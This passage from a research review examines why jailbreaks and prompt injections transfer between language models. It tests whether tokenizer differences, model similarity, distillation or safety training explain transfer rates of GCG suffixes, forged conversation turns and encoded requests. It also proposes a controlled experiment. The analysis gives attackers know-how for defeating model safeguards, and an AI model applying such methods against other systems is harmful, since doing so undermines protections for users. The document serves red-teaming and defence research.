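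Tokenizer differences don't easily explain this asymmetry. If they were the main obstacle, transfer should be about equally difficult in both directions. Token consistency does depend on direction, but hardly enough to explain a rate of at least 44% from Claude to Qwen and zero from Qwen to Claude. A better explanation is that an attack that overcomes strong safety training usually overcomes weaker training too. Angell and colleagues also linked a jailbreak's strength to its transfer in a study of 33 jailbreak strategies.

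Two biases affect the rates in opposite directions. Participants could reuse a successful idea on several models, which favours attacks that transfer. But many attacks failed when the organizers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, so some failures on other models may also be due to chance. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same asymmetry from an earlier competition with 1.8 million attempts. The organizers replayed 4,700 attacks on 19 models. One template, changed only by inserting the harmful task, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. These three models have different developers and tokenizers. Models from the same developer tended to fall for the same attacks, but those models share training methods as well as tokenizers.

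*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that persuasive injections transferred to other models at average rates of 82.5% from GPT-5 and 39.1% from DeepSeek-R1. Part of the gap arises because GPT-5 was the most robust model, so the average from GPT-5 covers only easier targets, while the average from DeepSeek-R1 includes GPT-5 as a target.

The LLMail-Inject challenge asked participants to write an email that would make an AI assistant send a message without the user's permission. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) collected attacks against Microsoft's Phi-3 and GPT-4o mini and later tried them on other models. The attacks succeeded 58.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 47.0% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5, all of which use the same tokenizer as GPT-4o mini. SecAlign 70B, a Llama model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection,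 uses a different tokenizer, but the attacks succeeded 32.0% of the time on it, more often than on GPT-5.

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, replayed only the attacks that had fully succeeded in this challenge and found much lower success rates. In the same 1,537 tests, the attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 7.6% of the time on Qwen3-30B. The tokenizer of gpt-oss is an extended version of GPT-4o mini's, while Qwen's is not, so having a tokenizer closer to GPT-4o mini's gave the attacks no advantage. Some of the difference between the two studies' results arises because Russinovich required the exact recipient and message, while Abdelnabi and colleagues counted any unauthorized tool call.

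In 73% of the failed attacks on gpt-oss, the model quoted the attacker's request while declining it, so it had read the text correctly. The challenge's prompts told the model to ignore instructions in emails. When Russinovich removed those warnings in a sample of 256 tests, the attack success rate rose from 7.0% to 25.4%.

Most of the attacks that transferred imitated the structure of a conversation, with fake turns or forged tool calls. They made up at least 90% of the successes on both models. Sixty-two attacks worked on both, compared with the eight expected if success on one model were unrelated to success on the other. Chat models mark the start and end of turns with special tokens that differ between model families, so a forged marker that one model reads as a single special token may be ordinary text to another. Its success on the second model presumably depends on that model recognizing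 what the text imitates, but the replay did not test this.

### Misspellings, encodings and rare languages

Some attacks disguise words instead of replacing them with gibberish. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists encodings, alternative alphabets, words broken up by separators, and languages rare in training text. The tokenizer could matter here because the disguise changes which tokens the model receives. To work, the disguised request must remain readable to the model but differ enough from the requests in its safety training that the model does not refuse. An attack that works on one model could fail on another that cannot read the request, or that reads it well enough to refuse.

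This explanation is plausible, but it has only been partly tested. *BitBypass* (2025), which hides part of a request in an encoded form, found that encoded prompts needed more tokens than plain ones under all ten tokenizers it tested, which use BPE, WordPiece or Unigram. The paper takes this as a sign that the attack works by disrupting tokenization, but an encoding that lengthens the text would usually increase the token count anyway. If the disruption does help the attack, the result counts against a defence based on different tokenizers, because the increase occurred with all ten. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes using this effect to defend models, with a filter that detects encoded text by its low number of characters per token.

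*TokSuite* (2025) measured how well models with different tokenizers perform ordinary tasks on altered text. Performance fell by 11% on average when lookalike letters from other alphabets replaced English ones, by 24% when the text was Farsi with misplaced invisible characters, and by 60% when Chinese was written in Latin letters. Models therefore read some disguises better than others. The tasks were harmless, so the results do not show whether disguising a harmful request also prevents refusals.

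In Russinovich's replay, encoded or otherwise obfuscated attacks succeeded only about 0.4% of the time on both gpt-oss and Qwen3. Participants had used these disguises mainly to get past the challenge's detectors, which the replay didn't include, so the low rate may have nothing to do with tokenizers. Tokenizers may not explain the results for rare languages either. Words in these languages usually take more tokens, but developers also provide less safety training in them, and none of these studies separates the two effects.

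### What a defence based on different tokenizers would leave open

Even if a different tokenizer stopped every optimized suffix, an attacker could still use readable prompts, so the benefit depends on how well those prompts work on the same target. In HarmBench, TAP prompts succeeded 82.4% of the time on Baichuan 2 13B, compared with 58.6% for GCG suffixes, so stopping the suffixes would not have affected the more effective attack. Attackers also do not need to reuse a fixed text. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a model to write injections against one commercial model, then used it successfully on others without further training. An attacking model like this writes new sentences for each target, and the target's tokenizer splits them like any other text.

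Blocking suffixes would help most on models that resist readable attacks. Claude 1 is the clearest example in HarmBench, where the suffixes worked for 11.0% of requests and the TAP prompts for none. However, Claude 1's different tokenizer did not stop those suffixes.

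## Experiments that vary the tokenizer

To separate the tokenizer's effect from that of training, researchers would have to change how a model splits text and keep everything else the same. Two jailbreak studies come closest. In one, researchers used two different tokenizers to write the same attack as text. In the other, researchers searched for strings that work under several tokenizers at once. Others have trained models that differ only in their tokenizer, or replaced a trained model's tokenizer, but they tested ordinary abilities rather than jailbreaks.

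### One attack written out with two tokenizers

In *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported a complete failure of transfer that they traced to the tokenizer. They attached an image encoder to Llama 2 7B and adjusted a picture until the combined model tended to agree to harmful requests. The encoder passes the picture to the language model as a list of vectors, which take the place of token embeddings. To turn these vectors into text, they found the tokens whose embeddings were closest to each vector and drew several strings at random from the resulting pool of words. They appended these strings to harmful requests, which they sent to other models.

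The lookup needs a vocabulary, and Niu and colleagues used the one from Llama 2's tokenizer for every target. For ChatGLM-6B, an early chat model for Chinese and English, they also tried the one from ChatGLM's own tokenizer. The table shows success rates in percent across nine categories of harmful request, as judged by Llama Guard 2. The averages weight each category equally.

| Target | Tokenizer used to write the strings | Lowest category | Average | Highest category |
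|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | Llama 2's | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGLM-6B | ChatGLM's | 15.2 | 24.3 | 43.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 2's | 36.4 | 69.2 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 7B | Llama 2's | 33.3 | 67.4 | 90.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2's | 42.4 | 58.3 | 73.3 |

Niu and colleagues argue that models trained on overlapping data learn similar embedding spaces, so the tokenizer is the main obstacle to transfer. The last three rows don't fit this explanation. Mistral, Gemma and GPT-3.5 also split text differently from Llama 2, yet strings written with Llama 2's tokenizer worked on them for more than half of the requests on average. Of the four targets whose tokenizers differ from Llama 2's, the strings failed on only one.

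The ChatGLM comparison also changed the text rather than the tokenizer that split it. ChatGLM used its own tokenizer both times, but the two lookups produced different strings, so it may have reacted to the words themselves. The comparison does not include random strings from ChatGLM's vocabulary, which would have shown whether the optimized picture contributed anything. There is reason to doubt that it did, because a lookup in ChatGLM's vocabulary only makes sense if vectors made for Llama 2 lie close to ChatGLM tokens with a related effect. Gupta and colleagues found that vectors optimized on one model hardly ever worked on an independently trained one.

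The high rates on the other targets should also be treated with caution. Yang and colleagues measured success rates of 1% to 16% on Gemma 7B for strings optimized on Llama 2, compared with 67% here. The studies used different requests and judges, and Niu and colleagues tried several strings per request. They do not report how often the targets answered without any string.

Their result applies to attacks that begin as vectors and become text only at the end. A GCG suffix is already fixed text when the attacker tries it on a new target, so the attacker can't use a second lookup to adapt it to the target's vocabulary.

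### Searching under several tokenizers at once

Nurlanov and colleagues developed RAILS, a search method that uses no gradients and therefore doesn't need the models to share a vocabulary. It makes random token changes to a string. Like Duan and colleagues' search for garbled text, it scores each candidate on every source model with that model's own tokenizer. It then keeps the candidate with the best combined score.

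When Nurlanov and colleagues tested the strings, the best transfer rates were 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo and 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three.

No single set of source models achieved all three rates, so an attacker who had to choose one set in advance would have done worse on at least one target. The rates for GPT-3.5 and Gemini come from a search on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen. That set reached only 12.2% on GPT-4, and the 22.0% comes from a set with Llama 3 in place of Llama 2.

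The rates also count a request as a success if any of up to 20 strings works. If every request were equally easy to break, 82.9% after 20 tries would correspond to about 8.5% per try, 51.2% to about 3.5%, and 22.0% to about 1.2%. Real requests vary in difficulty, so these per-try figures are only rough. The paper compares its rates with 53.5% on GPT-3.5 and 12.5% on Gemini for transferred GCG suffixes, but it describes GCG as a single-try method.

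### How many tokens stay the same

Nurlanov and colleagues also compared six tokenizers across all 30 ordered pairs. The mean vocabulary overlap was 49.0%. Token consistency, the share of a string's tokens that also appear under the other tokenizer, averaged 81.1% for strings from a single source model and 84.0% for strings from several.

Vocabulary overlap is low partly because the vocabularies differ in size. Llama 2's has 32,000 tokens and Gemini's has 256,000, so at most 12.5% of Gemini's tokens could be in Llama 2's vocabulary, and the measured figure is 9%. But attack strings use only a few of Gemini's tokens, and most of those are common enough to be in the smaller vocabulary too. The table gives percentages for some of the pairs, where "GPT" means the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

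| Direction | Vocabulary overlap | Token consistency, one source | Token consistency, several sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Gemini | 85 | 88 | 89 |
| Gemini to Llama 2 | 9 | 85 | 87 |
| Llama 2 to GPT | 54 | 86 | 84 |
| Qwen to GPT | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3 to GPT | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Baichuan 2 to Llama 2 | 10 | 54 | 66 |

Nurlanov and colleagues see the rise in average token consistency from 81.1% to 84.0% as a sign that a search on several models finds patterns that are preserved in all of those models' vocabularies. But most of the rise comes from Baichuan 2, which is not one of the commercial targets. Without the pairs that include it, average consistency rises by only about one percentage point, from 87.9% to 88.9%. Consistency from Llama 2's tokenizer to GPT's falls slightly. Transfer to Gemini rose from 31.7% with the best single source to 51.2% with the best set, and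 the changes in token consistency are too small to explain that improvement.

### Does a mix of tokenizers improve transfer?

Nurlanov and colleagues call optimization across tokenizers the key driver of transfer. Their detailed results can be used to check this claim, but the sample is small. Every transfer rate they report for RAILS corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 41, which is also the number of standard requests in the validation part of the HarmBench test set, according to *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) and *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). The table therefore shows how many of the 41 requests succeeded, with the percentage in brackets.

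| Source models | Tokenizers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1 | 21 (51.2%) | 4 (9.8%) | 2 (4.9%) |
| Llama 2 | 1 | 28 (68.3%) | 6 (14.6%) | 13 (31.7%) |
| Qwen | 1 | 29 (70.7%) | 4 (9.8%) | 9 (22.0%) |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 21 (51.2%) | 6 (14.6%) | 9 (22.0%) |
| Llama 2, Vicuna | 1 | 29 (70.7%) | 5 (12.2%) | 14 (34.1%) |
| Vicuna, Qwen | 2 | 32 (78.0%) | 5 (12.2%) | 14 (34.1%) |
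| Llama 2, Qwen | 2 | 32 (78.0%) | 6 (14.6%) | 19 (46.3%) |
| Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | 2 | 34 (82.9%) | 5 (12.2%) | 21 (51.2%) |
| Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen | 3 | 25 (61.0%) | 9 (22.0%) | 17 (41.5%) |

The single sources provide a natural experiment. Llama 3's vocabulary contains all of GPT-4's, and Qwen's contains 99% of it. Both models split the attack strings into almost the same tokens as the GPT models. Under Llama 2's tokenizer, which Vicuna shares, about 14% of the tokens do not appear in GPT's split. If changed tokens were a serious obstacle, Llama 3 and Qwen should be the better sources.

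Strings from the two sources whose tokens stay the same, Llama 3 and Qwen, were about as successful on the GPT models as strings from the two whose tokens partly change, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The first pair averaged 25 successes on GPT-3.5 and five on GPT-4, and the second averaged 24.5 and five. On GPT-3.5, Llama 3's strings worked for 21 requests and Llama 2's for 28, while Qwen's worked for 29 and Vicuna's for 21. On GPT-4, Llama 3 and Llama 2 tied at six, and Qwen and Vicuna tied at four. Results also differed greatly between sources that share a tokenizer: on Gemini, Llama 2 had 13 successes and Vicuna had two.

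This comparison covers only a modest drop in token consistency, from 100% to 86%, so it doesn't show what would happen on a target whose tokenizer broke up most of the string. The four source models also differ in their training, which could hide a small effect.

Some results for pairs do fit the paper's claim. Adding Vicuna to Llama 2, which has the same tokenizer, changed the count by at most one request on each target. Adding Qwen instead raised it from 28 to 32 on GPT-3.5 and from 13 to 19 on Gemini, with no change on GPT-4. But Qwen also comes from another developer and has different training data, while Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2. Qwen was also a better source than Vicuna on GPT-3.5 and Gemini when each was used alone. The gain could therefore come from mixing training histories rather than tokenizers.

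The paper's main example is the increase on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0% when Llama 3 replaces Llama 2 in the set. But the same replacement lowers the count from 34 to 25 on GPT-3.5 and from 21 to 17 on Gemini. It also adds almost no new way of splitting the text, because Llama 3's tokenizer splits the strings just as that of Qwen, which was already in the set.

On GPT-4, successes rose from five to nine out of 41, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) are 5% to 26% for five successes and 12% to 37% for nine. Both sets were tested on the same requests, so counting the requests whose outcome changed is more informative. In the case most favourable to the claim, four requests changed from failure to success and none changed the other way. If there were no real difference, four changes would all go in the same direction with a probability of one in eight,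 so even this result would not be unusual.

The best rates are also uncertain, with intervals of 69% to 91% for GPT-3.5 and 36% to 66% for Gemini. These intervals cover only chance variation between requests, not variation between runs of the random search, and a second run would find different strings. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* reports that transfer depends on the individual suffix as well as on the model and the request, based on 100 suffixes per request from different random starts.

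### Suffixes as starting points for another search

Liu and colleagues tested whether a suffix from one model could help a search on another. They began the search on the first model and finished it on the second, using the same total number of steps as an ordinary search. Because the second stage uses the target model, this is not transfer in the strict sense, but it does test whether anything in a suffix remains useful when the tokenizer changes.

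On Llama 2 7B, an ordinary search succeeded for 19.5% of the 159 test requests. Searches that began on Mistral, Starling or OpenChat succeeded for 28.9%, 29.6% and 25.2%, respectively. All three models descend from Mistral 7B, whose tokenizer differs from Llama 2's. Searches that began on Llama 2 itself had the highest success rate, 39.0%.

The benefit of the head start depended on the goal of the first-stage search. These rates come from a first stage with a simpler goal than GCG's usual one. When Liu and colleagues started from ordinary GCG suffixes from the same three models, the rates were 23.9%, 12.6% and 23.3%. They average 19.9%, about the same as without a head start. Suffixes from the simpler goal helped the attack on Llama 2, while the ordinary ones apparently did not. Since the two tokenizers were the same in both cases, the difference must come from the suffixes.

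The reverse direction allows a comparison between searches that began on models with the target's tokenizer and searches that began on models without it. The table leaves out searches that began on the target itself.

| Target | Start on Llama 2 | Start on another Mistral descendant |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 86.8% | 81.8%, 78.6% |
| OpenChat | 78.6% | 79.2%, 71.7% |
| Starling | 82.4% | 85.5%, 85.5% |

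Llama 2's suffixes were about as useful as starting points as those from models that share the target's tokenizer and much of its training. But an ordinary search already succeeded on these targets for 69% to 84% of requests, so a good starting point could not help much.

### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

*TokSuite* describes 14 models that are close to suitable for a clean test. They use existing tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2, and one that reads single bytes. The models are otherwise as similar as the researchers could make them. They have the same architecture, about a billion parameters excluding token embeddings, and the same mix of training text in five languages. A token that appears in several vocabularies starts with the same embedding in each of those models.

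The models still differ in size and in how much text they trained on. Each trained on the same number of tokens, so a more efficient tokenizer gave its model more text. The byte model trained on about 100 gigabytes, and the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer trained on 471. The researchers retrained four models on equal amounts of text and concluded that the difference in training text did not explain how well the models handled altered text. A larger vocabulary also needs more embeddings. According to Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, this alone makes the models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters.

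The tokenizer affects how these models respond to unusual text. The models lost between 17% and 27% of their accuracy, averaged over many kinds of alteration. They differed most clearly on styled Unicode characters, such as letters in circles. These reduced accuracy by 53% on average but by only 11% for the model with XGLM's tokenizer, which converts such characters to plain letters before splitting the text. This conversion would turn a jailbreak written in styled characters into plain text, but it would barely change a suffix made of ordinary letters and punctuation.

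A jailbreak test on the 14 models as they are would be meaningless because they have had no safety training for a suffix to overcome. The benchmark in *TokSuite* consists of multiple-choice questions, and the paper leaves instruction-following to future work.

Lopardo and colleagues evaluated these models together with two other collections in which only the tokenizer varies, for a total of 159 models. Their 48 benchmarks cover grammar, general knowledge, reasoning, spelling and similar abilities, but not refusals or jailbreaks. Among the 14 models, the choice of tokenizer changed the average score by 4.5 percentage points, and the score on one benchmark by 46. The researchers tried to predict performance from 29 tokenizer statistics, such as how strongly each tokenizer compresses text, but none worked reliably across collections, tasks and languages. These statistics describe a single tokenizer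 rather than a pair, so the result does not bear directly on vocabulary overlap, but it is a reason to test a model rather than infer its behaviour from its vocabulary.

### Giving a finished model a new tokenizer

A second approach is to take a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and replace its tokenizer. The new tokens need embeddings, and the model needs further training to use them. In *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025), researchers trained a copy of the original model with the new tokenizer to give the same stretches of text the same probabilities as the original did. They moved two chat models to the Qwen2 tokenizer and to single bytes, and tested them on seven ordinary benchmarks, including one that measures instruction following.

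| Model | Tokenizer | Average score | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | original | 59.3 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2 | 58.6 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | bytes | 52.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | original | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2 | 55.1 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | bytes | 50.6 | 44.3 |

None of the benchmarks tests jailbreaks, so it is unknown whether the models still refused harmful requests after the change. In a transfer test, a model damaged by the change could refuse less often, or agree and then give a useless answer. Either would change the attack success rate for reasons unrelated to how the tokenizer splits the suffix.

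Switching to Qwen2's tokenizer did the least damage to Llama 3.2, lowering its scores by less than a point on average, but it is also the least informative swap. Nurlanov and colleagues found that Llama 3 and an earlier Qwen model split attack strings into practically the same tokens. If Qwen2 splits them the same way, the model would receive almost the same tokens for a suffix before and after the swap. Switching to bytes changes nearly every token, but it lowered Llama 3.2's instruction-following score by more than a third.

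Better methods could ease this trade-off. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (Singh, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converts the teacher's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, a unit all tokenizers share. The student learns through an extra output for bytes, which the researchers remove after training. They conclude that neither their method nor any earlier one does best on every benchmark.

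Some quicker methods skip the training and calculate the new embeddings from existing ones. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes how an attacker can alter a vocabulary so that a model produces faulty output once the vocabulary is transplanted this way. Although this is deliberate sabotage, it shows that the transplant itself can change a model's behaviour. Any jailbreak test on a model with a new tokenizer would have to rule out this effect.

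### An experiment that would settle the question

The cleanest test would start with models like those in *TokSuite* and give them all the same instruction and safety training. The safety training should include preference optimization, because models that had it resisted suffixes best in the tests by Meade and colleagues. Before any attack, the researchers would check that the models answer ordinary questions and refuse harmful ones at similar rates.

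The most important control is a second model for each tokenizer, trained separately on the same data. The two models would split every suffix into the same tokens but have different weights, so transfer between them would show how much less often an attack succeeds because of the change in weights alone. Suppose suffixes succeed for 60% of requests on the source model, 40% on the second model with the same tokenizer, and 30% on models with other tokenizers. The new weights would account for 20 percentage points of the loss and the new tokenizer for 10. Without the second model, one might attribute all 30 points to the tokenizer. The comparison would be fair only if the two models with the same tokenizer differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data as much as the models with different tokenizers do.

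The tokenizers should also cover a wide range of token consistency. Most pairs in the RAILS study lie between 75% and 100%, which largely leaves out the cases where a tokenizer is most likely to stop an attack. A model that reads bytes would be an extreme case. If transfer fell steadily as consistency fell, while suffixes still worked on the twins, the tokenizer would be a barrier. If suffixes failed equally often on the twins, overfitting to the source model's weights would be the better explanation.

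The researchers would run many separate searches on each model and discard suffixes that do not survive conversion to text on the source model. They would then try each remaining suffix once per request on every other model. They should also send each target the plain requests and the requests with random strings of the same length, to show how easily any strange text makes it comply. Finally, they would test readable jailbreaks. If these worked equally well on all the models while suffixes failed only under a different tokenizer, general differences in safety training could not explain the failures.

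With access to the weights, the researchers could also feed the target a suffix split into the same tokens as in the source model, provided the target's vocabulary contains them all, and compare the result with sending the suffix as text. If the suffix worked only with the source model's tokens, the change of tokens would be the cause of its failure as text.

Such a study needs far more than 41 requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the transfer rate from 40% to 30%, it would need about 350 requests per condition, assuming separate samples. With 41 requests, it would have an 80% chance of detecting only a very large difference, such as a rise from 12% to about 38%. Using the same requests in every condition would reduce the number needed. Trying many suffixes on one request doesn't replace testing more requests, because some requests are easy to break with almost any suffix.

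Results from small models may not apply to larger ones. Models with a billion parameters may agree to a harmful request and still answer it poorly, so the judge should record refusal separately from answer quality. *TokSuite* offers some evidence that small models can show how larger ones process altered text. With the same tokenizer, models with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy on altered text.

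Replacing the tokenizer of an existing chat model would take less compute. This experiment would need a control model that goes through the same additional training but keeps its old tokenizer. Ordinary fine-tuning greatly weakened transferred attacks in Tan and colleagues' tests, so a drop in transfer after a tokenizer swap could come entirely from the training.

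## Model similarity, distillation and safety training as predictors of transfer

A tokenizer determines which tokens a model receives. The model turns those tokens into internal activations, and its safety training determines which activations lead to a refusal. Transfer might depend mainly on these later steps. If so, a suffix would work on two models that process text in similar ways, even if their tokenizers split it differently, but would fail on a model that receives exactly the same tokens and has much stronger safety training.

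### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell and colleagues tested the first half of this idea on 20 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sent each of the 10,329 resulting prompts to every model ten times.

To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded one vector of activations per instruction, taken at the end of the prompt about four-fifths of the way through the layers. Vectors from different models cannot be compared directly, because they differ in length and orientation. Angell and colleagues therefore looked up each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours within each model, meaning the instructions with the closest vectors. If G₁ and G₂ are the sets of links from instructions to their neighbours in the two models,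 the similarity is

|G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

An invented example uses four instructions and only the single nearest neighbour of each:

| Instruction | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | Bake a cake | Bake a cake |
| Bake a cake | Bake bread | Bake bread |
| Mend a bicycle | Decorate a room | Decorate a room |
| Decorate a room | Mend a bicycle | Bake a cake |

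Three of the five distinct links appear in both models, so the models' similarity is 0.6. With 10,000 instructions and 100 neighbours each, two unrelated models would score about 0.005 by chance. Angell and colleagues rarely measured more than 0.5. The measure doesn't compare individual tokens, so it works for models with different tokenizers.

They then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on a source model (its average score over ten answers) predicts whether it succeeds on a target model (a best score of at least 0.5). They measured this with the AUROC, which is the probability that a jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect prediction.

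No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, though some dissimilar pairs also had a high one. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the AUROC rose much more steadily with similarity. Only six of the models are that large, which gives 15 pairs. (The 380 pairs in the full study count each pair once per direction. Because Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, there are 190 separate values.)

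The AUROC can be high even when few jailbreaks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on a target, and those ten were the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1. The result therefore means that similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, though one may be vulnerable to far fewer than the other.

The effect of similarity is also hard to separate from that of a shared tokenizer. Of the 190 pairs, 57 come from a single family and share a tokenizer. If most of the highly similar pairs are among these, the shared tokenizer could account for part of the pattern.

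### Training one model on another's answers

Angell and colleagues dealt with this problem by making models from different families more alike. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. They distilled Llama 3.1 8B into Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B into Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B into Qwen2.5 14B. Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. It also trained on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safety training. The teachers never received a harmful request during distillation.

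Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. Gemma and Qwen had the largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they went from sharing about 44 out of 100 neighbours to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because those models already shared so much training.

Transfer from student to teacher increased after distillation in all three pairs. Within the fixed set, jailbreaks that were strong on the distilled student scored higher on the teacher than those that were strong on the student before distillation. Angell and colleagues also ran new GCG searches on the students before and after distillation, and the suffixes from the distilled students transferred better in every comparison.

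The student's own tokenizer splits the teacher's plain-text answers, and fine-tuning on them changes only the student's weights. The vocabulary overlap between the two models and the token consistency of any given suffix therefore stay the same, so the increase in transfer must come from the weights. The tokenizer mismatch may still have reduced transfer by a similar amount before and after fine-tuning.

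The experiment does not fully establish that similarity itself caused the increase, because training also changes which jailbreaks count as strong on the student. If the student became harder to jailbreak, only more powerful prompts would still qualify, and those would transfer better to any model. Training a second student on a third model's answers would have shown whether the gain depends on which model is the teacher.

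Zou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that distillation might explain why suffixes optimized on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, worked so well on GPT-3.5. They noted that attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models, and they suggested testing models distilled from Claude and GPT-4. They also optimized suffixes on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers. Of the source models they compared, these produced the suffixes with the highest average success rate against a group of black-box models. But the hypothesis predicts a particular advantage on Claude, which can't be detected from an average over several targets.

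Other results fit the hypothesis poorly. The better of Zou and colleagues' two Vicuna suffixes worked about as often on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5. In Nurlanov and colleagues' tests of RAILS, Vicuna tied for the worst of the four models used as the only source for attacks on GPT-3.5.

Distillation is a standard training technique, and developers may also use it on competitors' models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Angell and colleagues did not test commercial teachers. If their result extends to them, an open model trained on a commercial model's answers would be a better source of attacks on that commercial model, despite the different tokenizer. An attacker could also train such a model by asking the target only harmless questions.

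### What a successful suffix does to the target

Overall similarity between models does not explain how a suffix prevents a refusal. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* examines the mechanism using GCG suffixes for four models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. For each model, the researchers ran the search 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes. Their automated judge agreed with a human rater on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000 answers.

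The analysis relies on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues identified in 2024. To find it, researchers record a model's activations at the last token of many harmful and harmless prompts and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

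Let a be the activation for a harmful request alone and a′ the activation for the same request with a suffix. The product a · v, which the researchers call refusal connectivity, measures how strongly the plain request activates refusal. The suffix push is the amount by which the suffix reduces this value:

push = a · v − a′ · v

A suffix usually changes the activation in other ways too. The orthogonal shift is the length of the part of the change a′ − a perpendicular to v. In a two-dimensional example with v = (1, 0), if a suffix moves the activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5), the refusal connectivity of the request is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

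The researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a suffix would work on a request they had not optimized it for. The data included 990,000 suffix-request pairs for each model. The coefficients in the table are for a one-standard-deviation change in each feature, with the other two features included in the same regression.

| Feature | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5 |
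|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

All of these coefficients except −0.18 are statistically significant. A coefficient of 3.05 multiplies the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a 5% chance to about 53%. Push is the strongest predictor for every model except Vicuna, where the plain request's refusal connectivity matters more. The orthogonal shift has a smaller effect, whose direction varies between models. Similarity in meaning between two requests is a poor predictor of whether a suffix for one will work on the other.

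The first four columns concern transfer between requests on one model, so tokenizer differences cannot affect the results. Only the last column concerns transfer between models, and it is based on 9,900 combinations. The same features predicted success between models, with the same signs as on Qwen2.5.

In the opposite direction, from Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.2, so few suffixes transferred that no feature was significant. The researchers describe Llama 3.2 as the better aligned of the two models. Both directions involve the same two tokenizers, and Nurlanov and colleagues found that tokenizers from these two families split attack strings almost identically, so the asymmetry must come mostly from the models.

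The researchers also tested whether the features cause success or only correlate with it. Adding a reward for push to the GCG search on Llama 3.2 raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. In a smaller test, a reward for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. Both gains are small in absolute terms, and both tests measured transfer between requests on one model.

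The tokenizer could still affect transfer. If the target model splits the suffix into different tokens and processes it differently as a result, the suffix could push the model's activations less strongly away from the refusal direction. Researchers with access to the target's weights could measure this directly.

### Why similarity predicts transfer within families but not across them

The largest published set of GCG transfer rates gives contradictory results on whether model similarity predicts transfer. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) optimized suffixes for 100 requests on each of 20 open models and tried them on the others. They compared the models' activations on harmful prompts using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Gupta and colleagues applied to independent models.

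Within families, the rank correlation between CKA and transfer was +0.91, where +1 means that both rank all pairs in the same order. Across families, it was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have less transfer. Three other measures of similarity gave the same pattern, with correlations of +0.57 to +0.74 within families and −0.30 to −0.69 across them.

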